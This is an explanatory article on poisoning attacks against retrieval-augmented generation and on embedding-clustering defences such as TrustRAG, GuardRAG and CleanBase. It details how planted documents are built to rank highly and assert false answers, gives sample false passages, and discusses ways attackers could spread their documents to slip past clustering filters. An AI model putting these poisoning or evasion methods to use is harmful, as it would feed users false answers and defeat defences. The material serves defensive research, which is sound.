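# Detecting coordinated poisoned documents by clustering their embeddings

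## How retrieval works and how planted documents exploit it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question by fetching documents from a collection and having a language model write an answer from them. Search assistants, customer-support bots and company help desks work this way because operators can update the collection without retraining the model. But anyone who can add a document to the collection can also influence the answers. An attacker can write a document that supports a particular false answer and get it into the collection, which security researchers call poisoning. A poisoned document is one that an attacker planted to steer an answer, and any other document is clean, even if it is inaccurate.

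In coordinated poisoning, which is common, the attacker plants several documents that support the same false answer to the same question. Documents written for the same purpose tend to be similar, and software can measure that similarity. Some defences therefore group documents by similarity (clustering), pick out the group that looks suspicious, and delete it before the model reads it.

### From question to answer

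In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked a RAG system, "When did the Apple iPhone SE come out?" The question comes from Natural Questions (NQ), a benchmark of real Google searches whose document collection holds 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. The system has to find the few passages relevant to the phone's release date.

It does so with embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a long list of numbers, that represents a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. A neural network called an encoder computes one for every passage in advance, and the operator stores them in an index. When the question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the retriever, the component that does the searching, compares this vector with the stored ones. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors q and d:

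cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Some systems instead use the dot product, q · d, which also depends on the vectors' lengths. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found the dot product easier to exploit, probably because an attacker can raise the score by lengthening a document's vector as well as by turning it towards the question.

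The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores, known as the top k. Poisoning experiments mostly set k to 5, and many use Contriever, a fairly small encoder from 2021. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes the shift since then to encoders built from large language models, such as Qwen3-Embedding. The retrieval steps are the same for both kinds of encoder.

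Finally, the system puts the k passages and the question into a prompt. The prompt in Zou and colleagues' experiments tells the model to answer briefly from the passages, and to say it doesn't know if they contain no answer. Without an attack, their system answered 70% of the selected NQ questions correctly. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that when a passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the model often follows the passage, provided it is coherent and sounds authoritative. RAG depends on this behavior because the documents may be newer than the model, but the attack depends on it too.

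### How PoisonedRAG builds a document

An attacker may be able to add a document to the collection without breaking into anything. Many collections draw on Wikipedia, crawled web pages, uploaded files or internal wikis, and the operator does not control everyone who writes to these sources. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. The attacker in their study cannot read the collection or query the model, but knows the target question and has chosen a false answer to it.

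A planted document must rank in the top k for the question and lead the model to the false answer. These requirements conflict, because a document that only repeated the question would rank very high but would not assert the false answer. The attack in the PoisonedRAG paper meets them separately by joining a retrieval part, S, to an answer part, I. To make I, a language model writes a passage of about 30 words asserting the false answer. The attacker then checks that a model given only this passage repeats the false answer, and rewrites the passage if it doesn't. On NQ, this usually takes one or two attempts.

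How the attacker constructs S depends on what they know. In the black-box version, the attacker has no access to the retriever and copies the question into the document, because no text is more similar to the question than the question itself. For the iPhone question, one planted document repeats the question and then gives April 15, 2015 as the date Apple introduced the phone. GPT-4 answered with that date instead of the correct one, March 31, 2016. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and uses them to swap words in S one at a time to raise the similarity between the finished document and the question. The resulting document can begin with near-gibberish, although other word-swapping methods use only synonyms and produce more natural text.

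With five planted documents per question and PaLM 2 as the answering model, each version produced the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted NQ questions, so access to the retriever helped the attacker little here. Li and colleagues found that passages optimised against one retriever mostly fail when transferred to another. This should be less of a problem for an attacker who just copies the question.

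On NQ, documents with just the copied question ranked perfectly but succeeded 3% of the time. Documents with just the false statement succeeded only 69% of the time, because the retriever missed about half of them. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the false statement alone succeeded every time, so the copied question was unnecessary. A defence that only searched documents for the question's wording would miss such an attack.

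The 97% success rate comes from older models, and later results are lower. When Zhang and colleagues re-ran the black-box attack on NQ with GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 62% of the time. The retriever still returned nearly all the planted documents, so the attack was weaker because of the false statements, which GPT-4o-mini had also written. With GPT-4.1 writing them and GPT-4o-mini still answering, success rose to 84%. Across ten answering models of that generation, it ranged from 54% to 76%. More recent models are still vulnerable. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports success rates from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4, though it used 15 attack scenarios per model, too few to rank the models finely.

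An attacker has to guess a question's topic and gist, but not its exact wording. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question before retrieval, the documents written for the original wording still succeeded 87% of the time on NQ. This weakens the objection in *POISONCRAFT* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that it is highly unrealistic to assume attackers know the exact question. The attack in that paper works across arbitrary questions by steering the model to recommend a chosen website. Documents aimed at many questions at once are a different case from coordinated poisoning, and there is less reason to expect them to look alike.

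### Why attackers plant several

Zou and colleagues also measured how often the black-box attack succeeded with a fixed number of planted documents among the five given to the model. MS-MARCO, the third benchmark, consists of Bing searches.

| Planted documents among the five | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
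| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted document succeeds about half the time. Each additional one repeats the false answer and, because the number of retrieved passages (k) is fixed, displaces a passage that might have contradicted it. Retrieving more passages helps only partly. With k raised to 50 and five planted documents among those passages, the attack on HotpotQA still succeeded 41% of the time.

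The number of planted documents matters even more against defences that rely on agreement. Suppose a defence counts each retrieved document as one vote for the answer it supports. The attacker's answer wins once the planted documents outnumber the clean documents supporting the most common rival answer. More than half of k is always enough, but the attacker usually needs far fewer, because many clean passages are on topic without containing an answer. Zhang and colleagues found that for most of their NQ questions, only one of the top five passages supported the correct answer, so two planted documents would outvote it.

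RobustRAG, a defence that has the model answer from each document separately and then pools the keywords of those answers, protects much less well when several of the retrieved documents are planted. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee et al., 2025), which introduced a clustering defence of the same name, tested RobustRAG on NQ with a small Llama model. With one planted document in five, RobustRAG cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 27%. The rate rose to 46% with two planted documents, 63% with three and 83% with all five, compared with 98% for the undefended system.

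A defender can use the same arithmetic. When Zhang and colleagues added five passages supporting the correct answer to the NQ collection for each targeted question, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%. With thirty, it fell to 3%. They began each passage with the question, as the attacker does, so their passages competed on equal terms for places in the top five. An operator who does not know which questions are under attack could hardly do this for every question.

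Some attacks plant only one document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces CorruptRAG, which plants a single text per question to make the attack more feasible and stealthy. Zhurekbay and colleagues also limit their attacker to one document, which mentions the correct answer and explains it away. They reasonably argue that someone who can edit one public paragraph may well be unable to control five. A defense that looks for groups of planted documents can't detect a lone planted document, because there are no others for its embedding to be close to.

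### Clustering and K-means

Searching for exact copies does not catch coordinated poisoning. Zou and colleagues deleted every duplicate text from the poisoned collection, and the attack succeeded exactly as often as before because the language model had worded each false statement differently. The documents still share a subject and a conclusion, and comparing their embeddings can detect this similarity, which comparing their characters would miss.

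Clustering means dividing a set of points into groups so that points in the same group lie closer to each other than to the rest. K-means, the method that recurs most in this field, takes the number of groups K as given. For embeddings x₁, …, xₙ it looks for K centres μ₁, …, μ_K that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre:

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

The standard procedure starts from K initial centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. A bad choice of initial centres can lead to a poor solution, so programs commonly run the procedure several times with different initial centres and keep the best result.

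If all embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y), so a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.6 to one of 0.8. Within a group, the sum of squared distances to the centre equals the sum of squared distances over all pairs divided by the group's size. In an invented example, K-means divides five retrieved documents into K = 2 groups. Three documents are planted and have cosines of 0.95 with each other, while every other pair has a cosine of 0.6. Putting the three planted documents in one group and the two clean ones in the other gives a total squared distance to the group centres of 0.5, the lowest of any division. If only one of the five is planted, every pair has a cosine of 0.6. Every division into two groups then gives the same total, 1.2, so K-means returns an arbitrary one.

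The main pitfall of K-means with K = 2 is that it always produces two groups, even when there has been no attack. A defence therefore needs a second rule to decide which group to delete, if either.

Researchers faced this difficulty earlier when looking for poisoned training data, examples that teach a network to misclassify any input carrying a secret trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) explains that the network puts poisoned and ordinary examples in the same class for different reasons, and that the difference is visible in the activity of its last hidden layer. The method, *Activation Clustering*, trains the network on the suspect data, records that activity, compresses it to fewer dimensions and clusters it. K-means was faster and more accurate than three alternatives. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks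 and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that k-means splits the data in two even when nobody has poisoned it, and that the groups separate badly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel.

### How to score a defence

Four measures recur in the experiments. The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions that receive the attacker's answer. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of poisoned documents that a detector fails to flag. Clean-document loss, or the false-positive rate, is the share of clean documents that the detector removes. Answer accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly.

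Document-level measures do not translate directly into answer-level measures. Suppose an attacker plants five documents per question and the filter misses 20% of them. If the misses are bunched, all five survive for one question in five and the other questions are safe. If instead one document survives for every question, and the filter has removed the rest of the top five, the model reads only that passage, which the attacker had tested on its own. The attack could then succeed on almost every question, even though the miss rate is the same. A small percentage of clean documents lost can also be a large number of passages. In the NQ collection, a 1% loss means deleting nearly 27,000 clean passages while trying to remove the 500 that an attack on 100 questions would plant.

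The attack success rate depends on how replies are scored. Many experiments count a success whenever the false answer appears anywhere in the model's reply. Zou and colleagues checked this rule by hand and found that it was usually within five percentage points of human judgement for undefended systems. It is less accurate when a model mentions the false answer in order to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one document for each of 100 HotpotQA questions. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 replies, and a language model used as a judge classified 35 of those as endorsing it. Adding TrustRAG reduced the endorsements to 11 but left the number of replies containing the answer at 60, so the simpler rule showed no benefit from the defence.

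Refusals distort the attack success rate in the opposite direction. The usual definition counts a refusal as a failed attack, so a defence can bring the rate near zero by declining to answer most questions, as *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) observes. None of the papers reviewed there gives the share of refusals. Zhou and colleagues address the problem by defining the defender's aim as minimising the attack success rate while keeping accuracy above a set floor. Dahal and Xiong ask for four runs of every question, with and without the poison and with and without the defence, because a filter that deletes good evidence harms answers even when nobody is attacking.

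## Measurements of how closely poisoned documents lie together

Clustering can catch coordinated poisoning only if the documents planted for a question lie closer to each other than the clean documents retrieved with them. Vector arithmetic shows when to expect this, and the papers on the defences TrustRAG, GuardRAG and CleanBase report how often it happens.

### Two sources of closeness

Let q be the embedding of the question and d the embedding of a retrieved document, both scaled to length 1. The document's vector splits into a part that points along the question and a remainder at right angles to it:

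d = c q + √(1 − c²) u

The number c is the cosine similarity between the document and the question. The vector u, also of length 1, gives the direction of the remainder, which reflects what the question does not account for, such as the answer the document supports and its prose style.

Now take two documents that are equally close to the question, with remainders u₁ and u₂. When we multiply out their dot product, the cross terms vanish because both remainders are at right angles to q. The similarity of the two documents is then

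d₁ · d₂ = c² + (1 − c²) r

where r = u₁ · u₂ is the similarity of the remainders. If the documents have different cosines to the question, c₁ and c₂, then c₁c₂ replaces c² and √(1 − c₁²) √(1 − c₂²) replaces 1 − c².

| Similarity of the remainders, r | Similarity of the documents if c = 0.9 | Similarity of the documents if c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

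Two documents can be close because both resemble the question or because they share other content. If each document has a similarity of c = 0.9 to the question, the two have a similarity of 0.81 to each other even if they have nothing else in common. At c = 0.7, their similarity depends much more on the other content they share.

Planted documents match the question and assert the same false answer. In PoisonedRAG, one language model also writes all of them from a single prompt. Zhou and colleagues note that the documents differ only because the attacker varies the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its wording is.

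The retriever selects clean documents for their resemblance to the question too, so planted documents differ from them mainly in content. Suppose r is 0.8 for planted pairs and 0.4 for clean pairs. If every document has a cosine of 0.7 with the question, planted pairs are more similar than clean pairs by about 0.2. If every document has a cosine of 0.9, the difference is less than 0.1. Clustering should therefore be harder for questions that many clean passages match closely.

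In practice, planted documents often have a higher c than clean ones. CorruptRAG, for example, fills in a short template that contains the question and presents the false answer as an update. *CamoDocs* (2026) points out that such a document contains little else, so the question dominates its embedding.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues helps separate the two sources. They planted five documents per question, once with the question's text in front and once without it, and then ran TrustRAG's filter, which deletes a tight group from the retrieved documents. On HotpotQA, the planted documents made up all of the retrieved documents when they included the question and 99% when they didn't. The filter cut these shares to 0% and 1%. Shared content was evidently enough for the filter to detect the group, although the filter also compares wording, so this doesn't test the embeddings alone. On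 NQ, the filter cut the planted share from 96% to 1% with the question, but only from 48% to 10% without it. The weaker result without the question doesn't necessarily mean that the planted documents were further apart, because the retriever had returned fewer of them to form a group.

### What the plots can and cannot show

All three teams present plots of embeddings as evidence. Zhou and colleagues plot the documents retrieved for one NQ question as the number of planted documents rises from one to five. A single planted document lies among the clean ones, but more than two form a distinct cluster. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) plot the planted documents for ten randomly chosen NQ questions with 200 clean documents on similar topics. Each question's planted documents form a tight cluster, while the clean documents are scattered.

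These plots reduce hundreds of dimensions (768 in the CleanBase experiment) to two. Jin and colleagues used t-SNE, a popular method designed to keep neighbouring points together. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that we cannot infer the strength of a cluster from a t-SNE plot. One reason is that t-SNE gives the same result if we add a constant to every squared distance.

In the earlier K-means example, with embeddings of length 1, planted pairs had a cosine of 0.95 (a squared distance of 0.1) and all other pairs had a cosine of 0.6 (a squared distance of 0.8). Adding 1 to each squared distance gives 1.1 and 1.8, which correspond to a second set of documents with cosines of 0.45 and 0.10. t-SNE would draw both sets alike, even though the planted documents are near-copies in the first and only loosely related in the second, so the plot would not help a defender choose a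 similarity threshold.

t-SNE plots can also hide clusters. In the experiments of *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, a small number of adversarially chosen points largely masked the cluster structure, and outliers disappeared into clusters. A plot without a visible clump is therefore weak evidence that an attack has avoided clustering. This limitation applies to the t-SNE plots that *CamoDocs* uses to illustrate that its deliberately varied documents are more dispersed than those of older attacks. Researchers have to measure distances in the original embedding space to find out how close planted documents are.

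### Distances among retrieved documents

Zhou and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between document embeddings for three kinds of pair: two poisoned documents, two clean ones, and one of each. They present the similarities as overlaid distributions and conclude that poisoned documents resemble each other more than clean ones do. The three kinds of pair also differ in ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap.

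More detailed figures come from Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*. They took 100 questions from each of NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO and attacked every question in three ways: with black-box PoisonedRAG, with white-box PoisonedRAG and with POISONCRAFT. That makes 900 cases, for which each attack supplied five documents per question. They embedded the retrieved documents with BGE, an encoder separate from the retriever, and measured the straight-line distances between the vectors, all of length 1. The averages were:

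| Pair of documents | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean documents | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Two planted, black-box PoisonedRAG | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Two planted, white-box PoisonedRAG | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Two planted, POISONCRAFT | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| One planted (black-box PoisonedRAG) and one clean | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Distances of 0.68, 0.52 and 0.38 correspond to cosines of about 0.77, 0.86 and 0.93. The shared question alone can hardly produce a cosine of 0.93, because with r = 0 in the formula, each document would need a cosine of 0.96 with the question, which would make it almost a copy. The planted passages that Jiao and colleagues print as examples don't repeat the question. Five of them say, in slightly different words, that a football statistics body voted Peter Schmeichel, a goalkeeper, the world's best defender in 1992.

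In 896 of the 900 cases, the planted documents were on average closer to each other than to the clean ones. This test is easy to pass. On NQ and HotpotQA, the clean documents were also closer to each other, on average, than to the planted ones, so a group of clean documents would often pass too. The first four rows of the table give better evidence, because they show that planted pairs were closer than clean pairs under every attack and on every benchmark.

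Jiao and colleagues also ran a clustering algorithm on each case, and in 862 of the 900 it put all the retrieved planted documents into one cluster. The 38 exceptions all involved PoisonedRAG. Of these, 28 involved the white-box version, and 28 occurred on MS-MARCO. However, a cluster that contains all the planted documents may also contain clean ones.

Clean documents can also share content, for example when several pages repeat one fact, and then r is high for them too. For the question of which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, five planted passages named Montgomery County and four clean ones correctly named Lehigh County. The two closest passages, at a distance of 0.31, were both clean, and both describe Macungie as the county's second-oldest borough and a suburb of Allentown. No planted passage had a neighbour nearer than 0.35, and all nine passages ended up in one cluster. For the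 Schmeichel question, by contrast, every planted passage had a neighbour within 0.37, while no clean passage had one nearer than 0.61.

Another reason MS-MARCO is the least favourable benchmark is that the planted documents from black-box PoisonedRAG lay closer to the clean documents there (a distance of 0.60) than the clean documents lay to each other (0.68). The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the planted documents have a cosine of 0.9 with the question and the clean ones 0.7, and r is 0.4 for any pair that includes a clean document. Two clean documents then have a similarity of 0.69, while a clean and a planted document have a similarity of 0.75. The planted documents sit near the middle of the retrieved set, with the clean ones spread around them. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that attacks were more effective when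 the planted documents lay close to the retrieved clean documents.

It is somewhat unclear how close together clean documents normally lie. In a separate calibration, Jiao and colleagues retrieved ten clean documents for each of 300 other questions and found an average distance of 0.88 (a cosine of about 0.62), far above the distances of 0.65 to 0.68 in the table. The table may cover mostly higher-ranked documents, which tend to be more alike. Even so, a defence that assumes a fixed normal distance would behave quite differently depending on which figure it used.

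### Distances across a whole collection

Jin and colleagues tested whether planted documents stand out in the entire collection before anyone asks a question. They planted five black-box PoisonedRAG documents for each of 100 NQ questions and embedded the whole collection with a version of Contriever trained on MS-MARCO. Pairs planted for the same question had consistently high cosine similarity. The similarity of randomly chosen clean pairs varied widely, roughly following a bell curve.

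However, two passages drawn at random from Wikipedia usually share neither a question nor a subject, so almost any two texts on one subject would look close by comparison. In a large collection, the clean passages that are hard to tell from planted ones are those about the same person, town or film, and the random sample contains hardly any of these. The distributions show that planted documents are unusually similar, but not how many clean documents are equally similar to their nearest neighbours.

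How closely poisoned documents lie together also depends on the encoder. Jin and colleagues kept the black-box PoisonedRAG documents and changed only the encoder that CleanBase uses to compare them. CleanBase flags groups of three or more documents in which every pair is more similar than a threshold, which it sets from the similarities in the collection. On NQ, it missed 10% of the planted documents with the MS-MARCO version of Contriever, 42% with the original Contriever and 93% with ANCE. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers, it did best with the original Contriever, missing none, and missed 4% with the MS-MARCO version and 26% with ANCE.

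This may be partly because encoders differ in how much of the embedding space they use. Li and colleagues review evidence that language models often crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. In such a model, a cosine of 0.9 is weak evidence that two texts are related, and planted documents are harder to distinguish from the rest. Measurements made with one encoder therefore don't carry over to another. Most of those described here come from fairly small, older models, and newer retrievers built on large language models may arrange the same documents differently.

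CleanBase's miss rate for these documents on NQ rose from 10% to 91% when it used the dot product instead of cosine similarity. The vectors of planted documents point in similar directions, but the dot product also depends on the vectors' lengths.

### Whether optimisation tightens the group

Zhou and colleagues say that swapping words to bring each document closer to the question, as white-box PoisonedRAG does, produces "even tighter clusters". They argue from the attacker's objective: if every document moves towards the same point, the documents should move towards each other. We can rewrite the formula to see when this is right. If s is the similarity of two documents, then

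1 − s = (1 − c²)(1 − r)

If r stays the same, raising c makes the right-hand side smaller and so brings the documents closer together. But this assumes that the word swaps don't change r. Zhou and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence either way, because most of them used documents that left out the question's text and so had no retrieval part to optimise.

The other two teams found the opposite. In Jiao and colleagues' measurements, white-box documents were about 0.14 further apart than black-box ones on all three benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect because their black-box passages seem to have lacked the copied question that the standard attack puts in front. Jin and colleagues included it and found an even sharper difference between the two kinds of document. Across six collections, CleanBase missed an average of 34.2% of white-box documents and 5.7% of black-box ones. On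 NQ, it missed 72.6% and 9.6%, respectively.

CleanBase also missed a larger share of white-box documents on HotpotQA (24% against 1%), FiQA (38% against 4%) and the fact-checking collections FEVER (66% against 13%) and SciFact (4% against none). It missed a smaller share only on ArguAna (0.2% against 6%), where the task is to find a counterargument.

Jin and colleagues explain that the white-box attack optimises each document towards the question separately, and that nothing in the procedure keeps the documents similar to each other. The formula suggests a possible, more specific explanation, which none of these experiments tested directly. Black-box documents all begin with the same words, the question itself. The white-box attack chooses which words to swap at random positions, so five runs are likely to produce five different strings. Anything those strings contribute besides closeness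 to the question would go into the remainders and make them less alike.

A fall in r can outweigh the gain in c, as an invented example shows. Suppose the black-box documents have c = 0.8 and r = 0.8, which gives a similarity of 0.93, and optimisation raises c to 0.9. If r stayed at 0.8, the similarity would rise to 0.96, as Zhou and colleagues expect. If r fell to 0.4, the similarity would drop to 0.89, even though every document is now nearer to the question. With c at 0.9, the similarity ends up lower than before whenever r falls below about 0.62.

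There may be a further reason in Jiao and colleagues' measurements. The attacker chose the swaps to raise similarity as computed by the retriever, but the team measured distances with BGE. Nonsense words that raise similarity in one encoder may not raise c in another, and they would still lower r. Measuring c and r for the same documents before and after optimisation could settle the matter.

The disagreement is smaller than it first looks. In Jiao and colleagues' data, white-box documents were still closer together than clean ones (about 0.5 against 0.65 to 0.68), and the clustering algorithm put all the retrieved white-box documents into a single group in 272 of 300 cases. Optimised documents therefore do cluster, but less tightly than documents that copy the question. CleanBase's miss rates magnify the difference because CleanBase applies a similarity threshold, and a modest fall in similarity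 can move most pairs from just above the threshold to just below it.

Word swaps did not increase PoisonedRAG's success on NQ, but they give the attacker some protection from detection, even though they were not meant to evade a defence. Attackers who deliberately spread out their documents' embeddings should be harder to detect.

CleanBase's results for other attacks fit the idea that poisoned documents lie close together because they share text. Jin and colleagues tested several attacks that plant an instruction telling the model to give a certain answer to a certain question. They also tested Phantom, in which the planted documents are retrieved whenever a question contains a chosen trigger word, and GASLITE, an attack on embedding-based search.

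| Attack | Text of the planted documents | Missed on NQ | Missed on average, six collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | One fixed template | 0% | 0% |
| Mixed instructions | Templates drawn at random from several kinds | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Copied question, then a differently worded false statement | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Phantom | Optimised strings, then a command | 19.9% | 16.5% |
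| PoisonedRAG, white-box | Separately optimised words, then a differently worded false statement | 72.6% | 34.2% |
| GASLITE | Fixed opening text, then optimised words | 0% | 0% |

Apart from GASLITE, the miss rate rises as the documents have less text in common.

### Attacks aimed at many questions

So far the planted documents have all had the same target question. An attacker who wants to influence hundreds of questions may not be able to afford five documents for each, and could instead sort the questions into groups and plant one document per group. The documents then lose the first source of closeness. Suppose two of them target different questions whose embeddings have a cosine of g, and their remainders are unrelated to either question. Their similarity is then

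c² g + (1 − c²) r

If two documents each have a cosine similarity of c = 0.9 to their target questions, and those questions have a similarity of g = 0.3 to each other, the similarity between the documents cannot exceed 0.43. This holds even if the remainders of their embeddings, the parts not aligned with the questions, are identical. Two documents that target the same question would have a similarity of at least 0.81, unless their remainders pointed in opposing directions. If c is only 0.7, the maximum for different questions rises to 0.66. Documents that target different questions can thus look alike only if they share a lot of content and don't match their questions too closely.

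CleanBase caught every GASLITE document on all six collections, even though the attack, from *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), can target many questions at once, which might be expected to help its documents escape detection. Jin and colleagues attribute this result to the documents' strong alignment with the targeted questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because CleanBase missed a third of the white-box PoisonedRAG documents, which are optimised for the same kind of alignment.

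The way the documents are built is a better explanation for the high r. Each GASLITE document opens with the same fixed passage, which carries the attacker's message, and the attack optimises only the string after it. The shared passage keeps r high however much the strings differ.

Jin and colleagues also adapted the attack to their own set-up, in which several documents serve each set of target questions. Without a defence, all five passages retrieved for a targeted question were planted on every collection except ArguAna, where four in five were. The planted documents were apparently retrieved for the same questions rather than each for different ones, so they kept the first source of closeness as well.

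The same is largely true of POISONCRAFT, whose documents lay closest together in Jiao and colleagues' measurements. Although the attack can be used for any question, Jiao and colleagues generated five versions for each question, all from a fixed template with a list of frequent keywords and an optimised ending of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Having the same target and template explains why the distances were as small as 0.22.

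Neither experiment covers an attacker who plants only one document for each group of questions. If a defence clusters only the retrieved documents, those would normally include just one of the attacker's. A scan of the whole collection could still find the planted documents if they all contained the same passage, because it compares documents regardless of which question they serve. To avoid that too, the attacker would have to rewrite the message for each document.

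## Experiments with K-means on the retrieved documents

TrustRAG applies K-means to the documents retrieved for one question, before the language model reads them. This takes little compute because the filter doesn't process the rest of the collection, but it leaves only five points to cluster in most of the experiments.

### How TrustRAG's filter works

To filter the retrieved documents, Zhou and colleagues first embed them with SimCSE, an encoder trained to place sentences of similar meaning close together, rather than with the retriever's own encoder. They then use K-means to divide the documents into two groups. They chose K = 2 because more groups would only split up the clean documents and require extra rules to merge them again.

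The filter then measures how alike the documents in each group are. It uses the cosine similarity of their embeddings, with a threshold of 0.85, and their ROUGE-L score, with a threshold of 0.25. ROUGE-L measures shared wording, and researchers devised it to grade automatic summaries. It depends on the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest list of words that occur in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that list has L words and the texts have m and n words, the usual version of the score is

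ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

One sample question in Zhou and colleagues' paper asks how many seasons the television series *The OC* had. Two planted passages, 38 and 36 words long, begin with the question and give the false answer of five. Their longest common subsequence has 15 words, eight of them from the question, so their ROUGE-L is 30/74, or about 0.41. Without the question, the score would be 14/58, or 0.24, just under the threshold. A clean passage about one of the show's catchphrases shares at most four words in order with the second planted passage, which gives a score of about 0.11.

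The filter deletes a group whose documents are too similar. The word-overlap test is meant to spare clean documents, which may be close in meaning but rarely share so much wording. It also spares a group that mixes a planted document with clean ones, which Zhou and colleagues prefer to keep whole, leaving the planted document to a later check by a language model.

Either group, both or neither may look suspicious. If one does, the filter deletes it and passes on the other. The detection results show what happens in the remaining cases. They use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of deleted documents that were planted) and recall (the share of planted documents that the filter deleted):

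F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When all five documents were planted, the filter reached an F1 of 98.1 out of 100 on NQ with the BGE encoder. Each of the two groups can contain at most four of the five documents, so deleting only one group would give a recall of at most 80% and an F1 of at most 88.9. The filter must therefore have deleted both groups for most questions, leaving the model no documents. When no document was planted, the filter kept 87.6% of the clean ones, so it usually deleted neither group. Without the word-overlap test, it kept only 51.4%, about what it would keep if it always deleted one of the two groups.

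### A worked example

Suppose an attacker plants three passages about *The OC*, and the retriever returns them with two clean ones. In this invented example, the cosine similarity is 0.92 between any two planted passages, 0.62 between the two clean ones, and 0.60 between any planted passage and any clean one.

Putting the three planted passages in one group and the two clean ones in the other gives a total squared distance to the group centres of 0.16 + 0.38 = 0.54, the lowest of any division. The next best division, which isolates one clean passage and puts the other with the planted ones, gives 0.72. K-means therefore separates the planted passages from the clean ones, and the filter examines each group:

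| Group | Average cosine similarity | Average ROUGE-L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three planted passages | 0.92 | 0.41 | Delete |
| Two clean passages | 0.62 | 0.11 | Keep |

If the planted passages had a ROUGE-L of only 0.22 but their embeddings were just as close as before, the filter would keep all five documents. If the two clean passages were near-copies of one encyclopedia entry, the filter would delete them along with the planted ones.

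In the real case, the filter deleted both planted passages and kept the three clean ones, but none of those answered the question. One was about the catchphrase, and the other two were about pepper spray, whose active ingredient is also abbreviated OC. The model gave the correct answer, four seasons, from memory. Clustering would therefore help less when an operator relies on retrieval for facts the model never learned.

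### Detection rates

Zhou and colleagues measured detection with the encoders BGE, SimCSE and BERT. BERT is an older general-purpose language model that was not specifically trained to compare sentences. The table gives F1 scores on NQ. For comparison, the last column shows the score a filter would get by deleting all five documents.

| Planted documents among the five | BGE | SimCSE | BERT | BGE without the word-overlap test | Deleting everything |
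|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 93.8 | 100 |
| 4 | 90.8 | 92.6 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 88.9 |
| 3 | 96.9 | 94.3 | 87.4 | 86.7 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 89.5 | 84.9 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 57.1 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 27.5 | 33.3 |

The last column matters because a high F1 is easier to get when most of the documents are planted. Compared with deleting everything, the filter's F1 of 90.8 with four planted documents is barely better, while its 89.5 with two is far better. The results for two and three planted documents are therefore the best evidence that the filter can separate planted documents from clean ones.

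The filter almost never works when there is only one planted document, and this is partly by design. Without the word-overlap test, F1 rises from 3.0 to 27.5, but only because the filter then deletes a group every time and sometimes removes the planted document by chance. It also deletes about half of the clean documents.

BERT does noticeably worse than BGE and SimCSE, and with four planted documents it scores below the filter that deletes everything. Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the filter works with any of the three encoders, and that operators needn't choose one carefully, is therefore roughly right only for BGE and SimCSE. Results also depend on the benchmark. With two planted documents and BGE, F1 was 90.2 on HotpotQA but 73.4 on MS-MARCO, where Jiao and colleagues also found planted and clean documents closest together.

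The exact thresholds seem to matter little for the documents that Zhou and colleagues tested. In a later version of the paper, they varied the ROUGE-L threshold from 0.20 to 0.30 and the cosine threshold from 0.80 to 0.90. F1 changed by at most 1.3%, and the share of clean documents kept changed by at most 1.8%. The thresholds could matter more for other documents. For example, the *OC* passages without the question, at 0.24, would be above a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.20 but below one of 0.30.

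### Clustering and the language-model check

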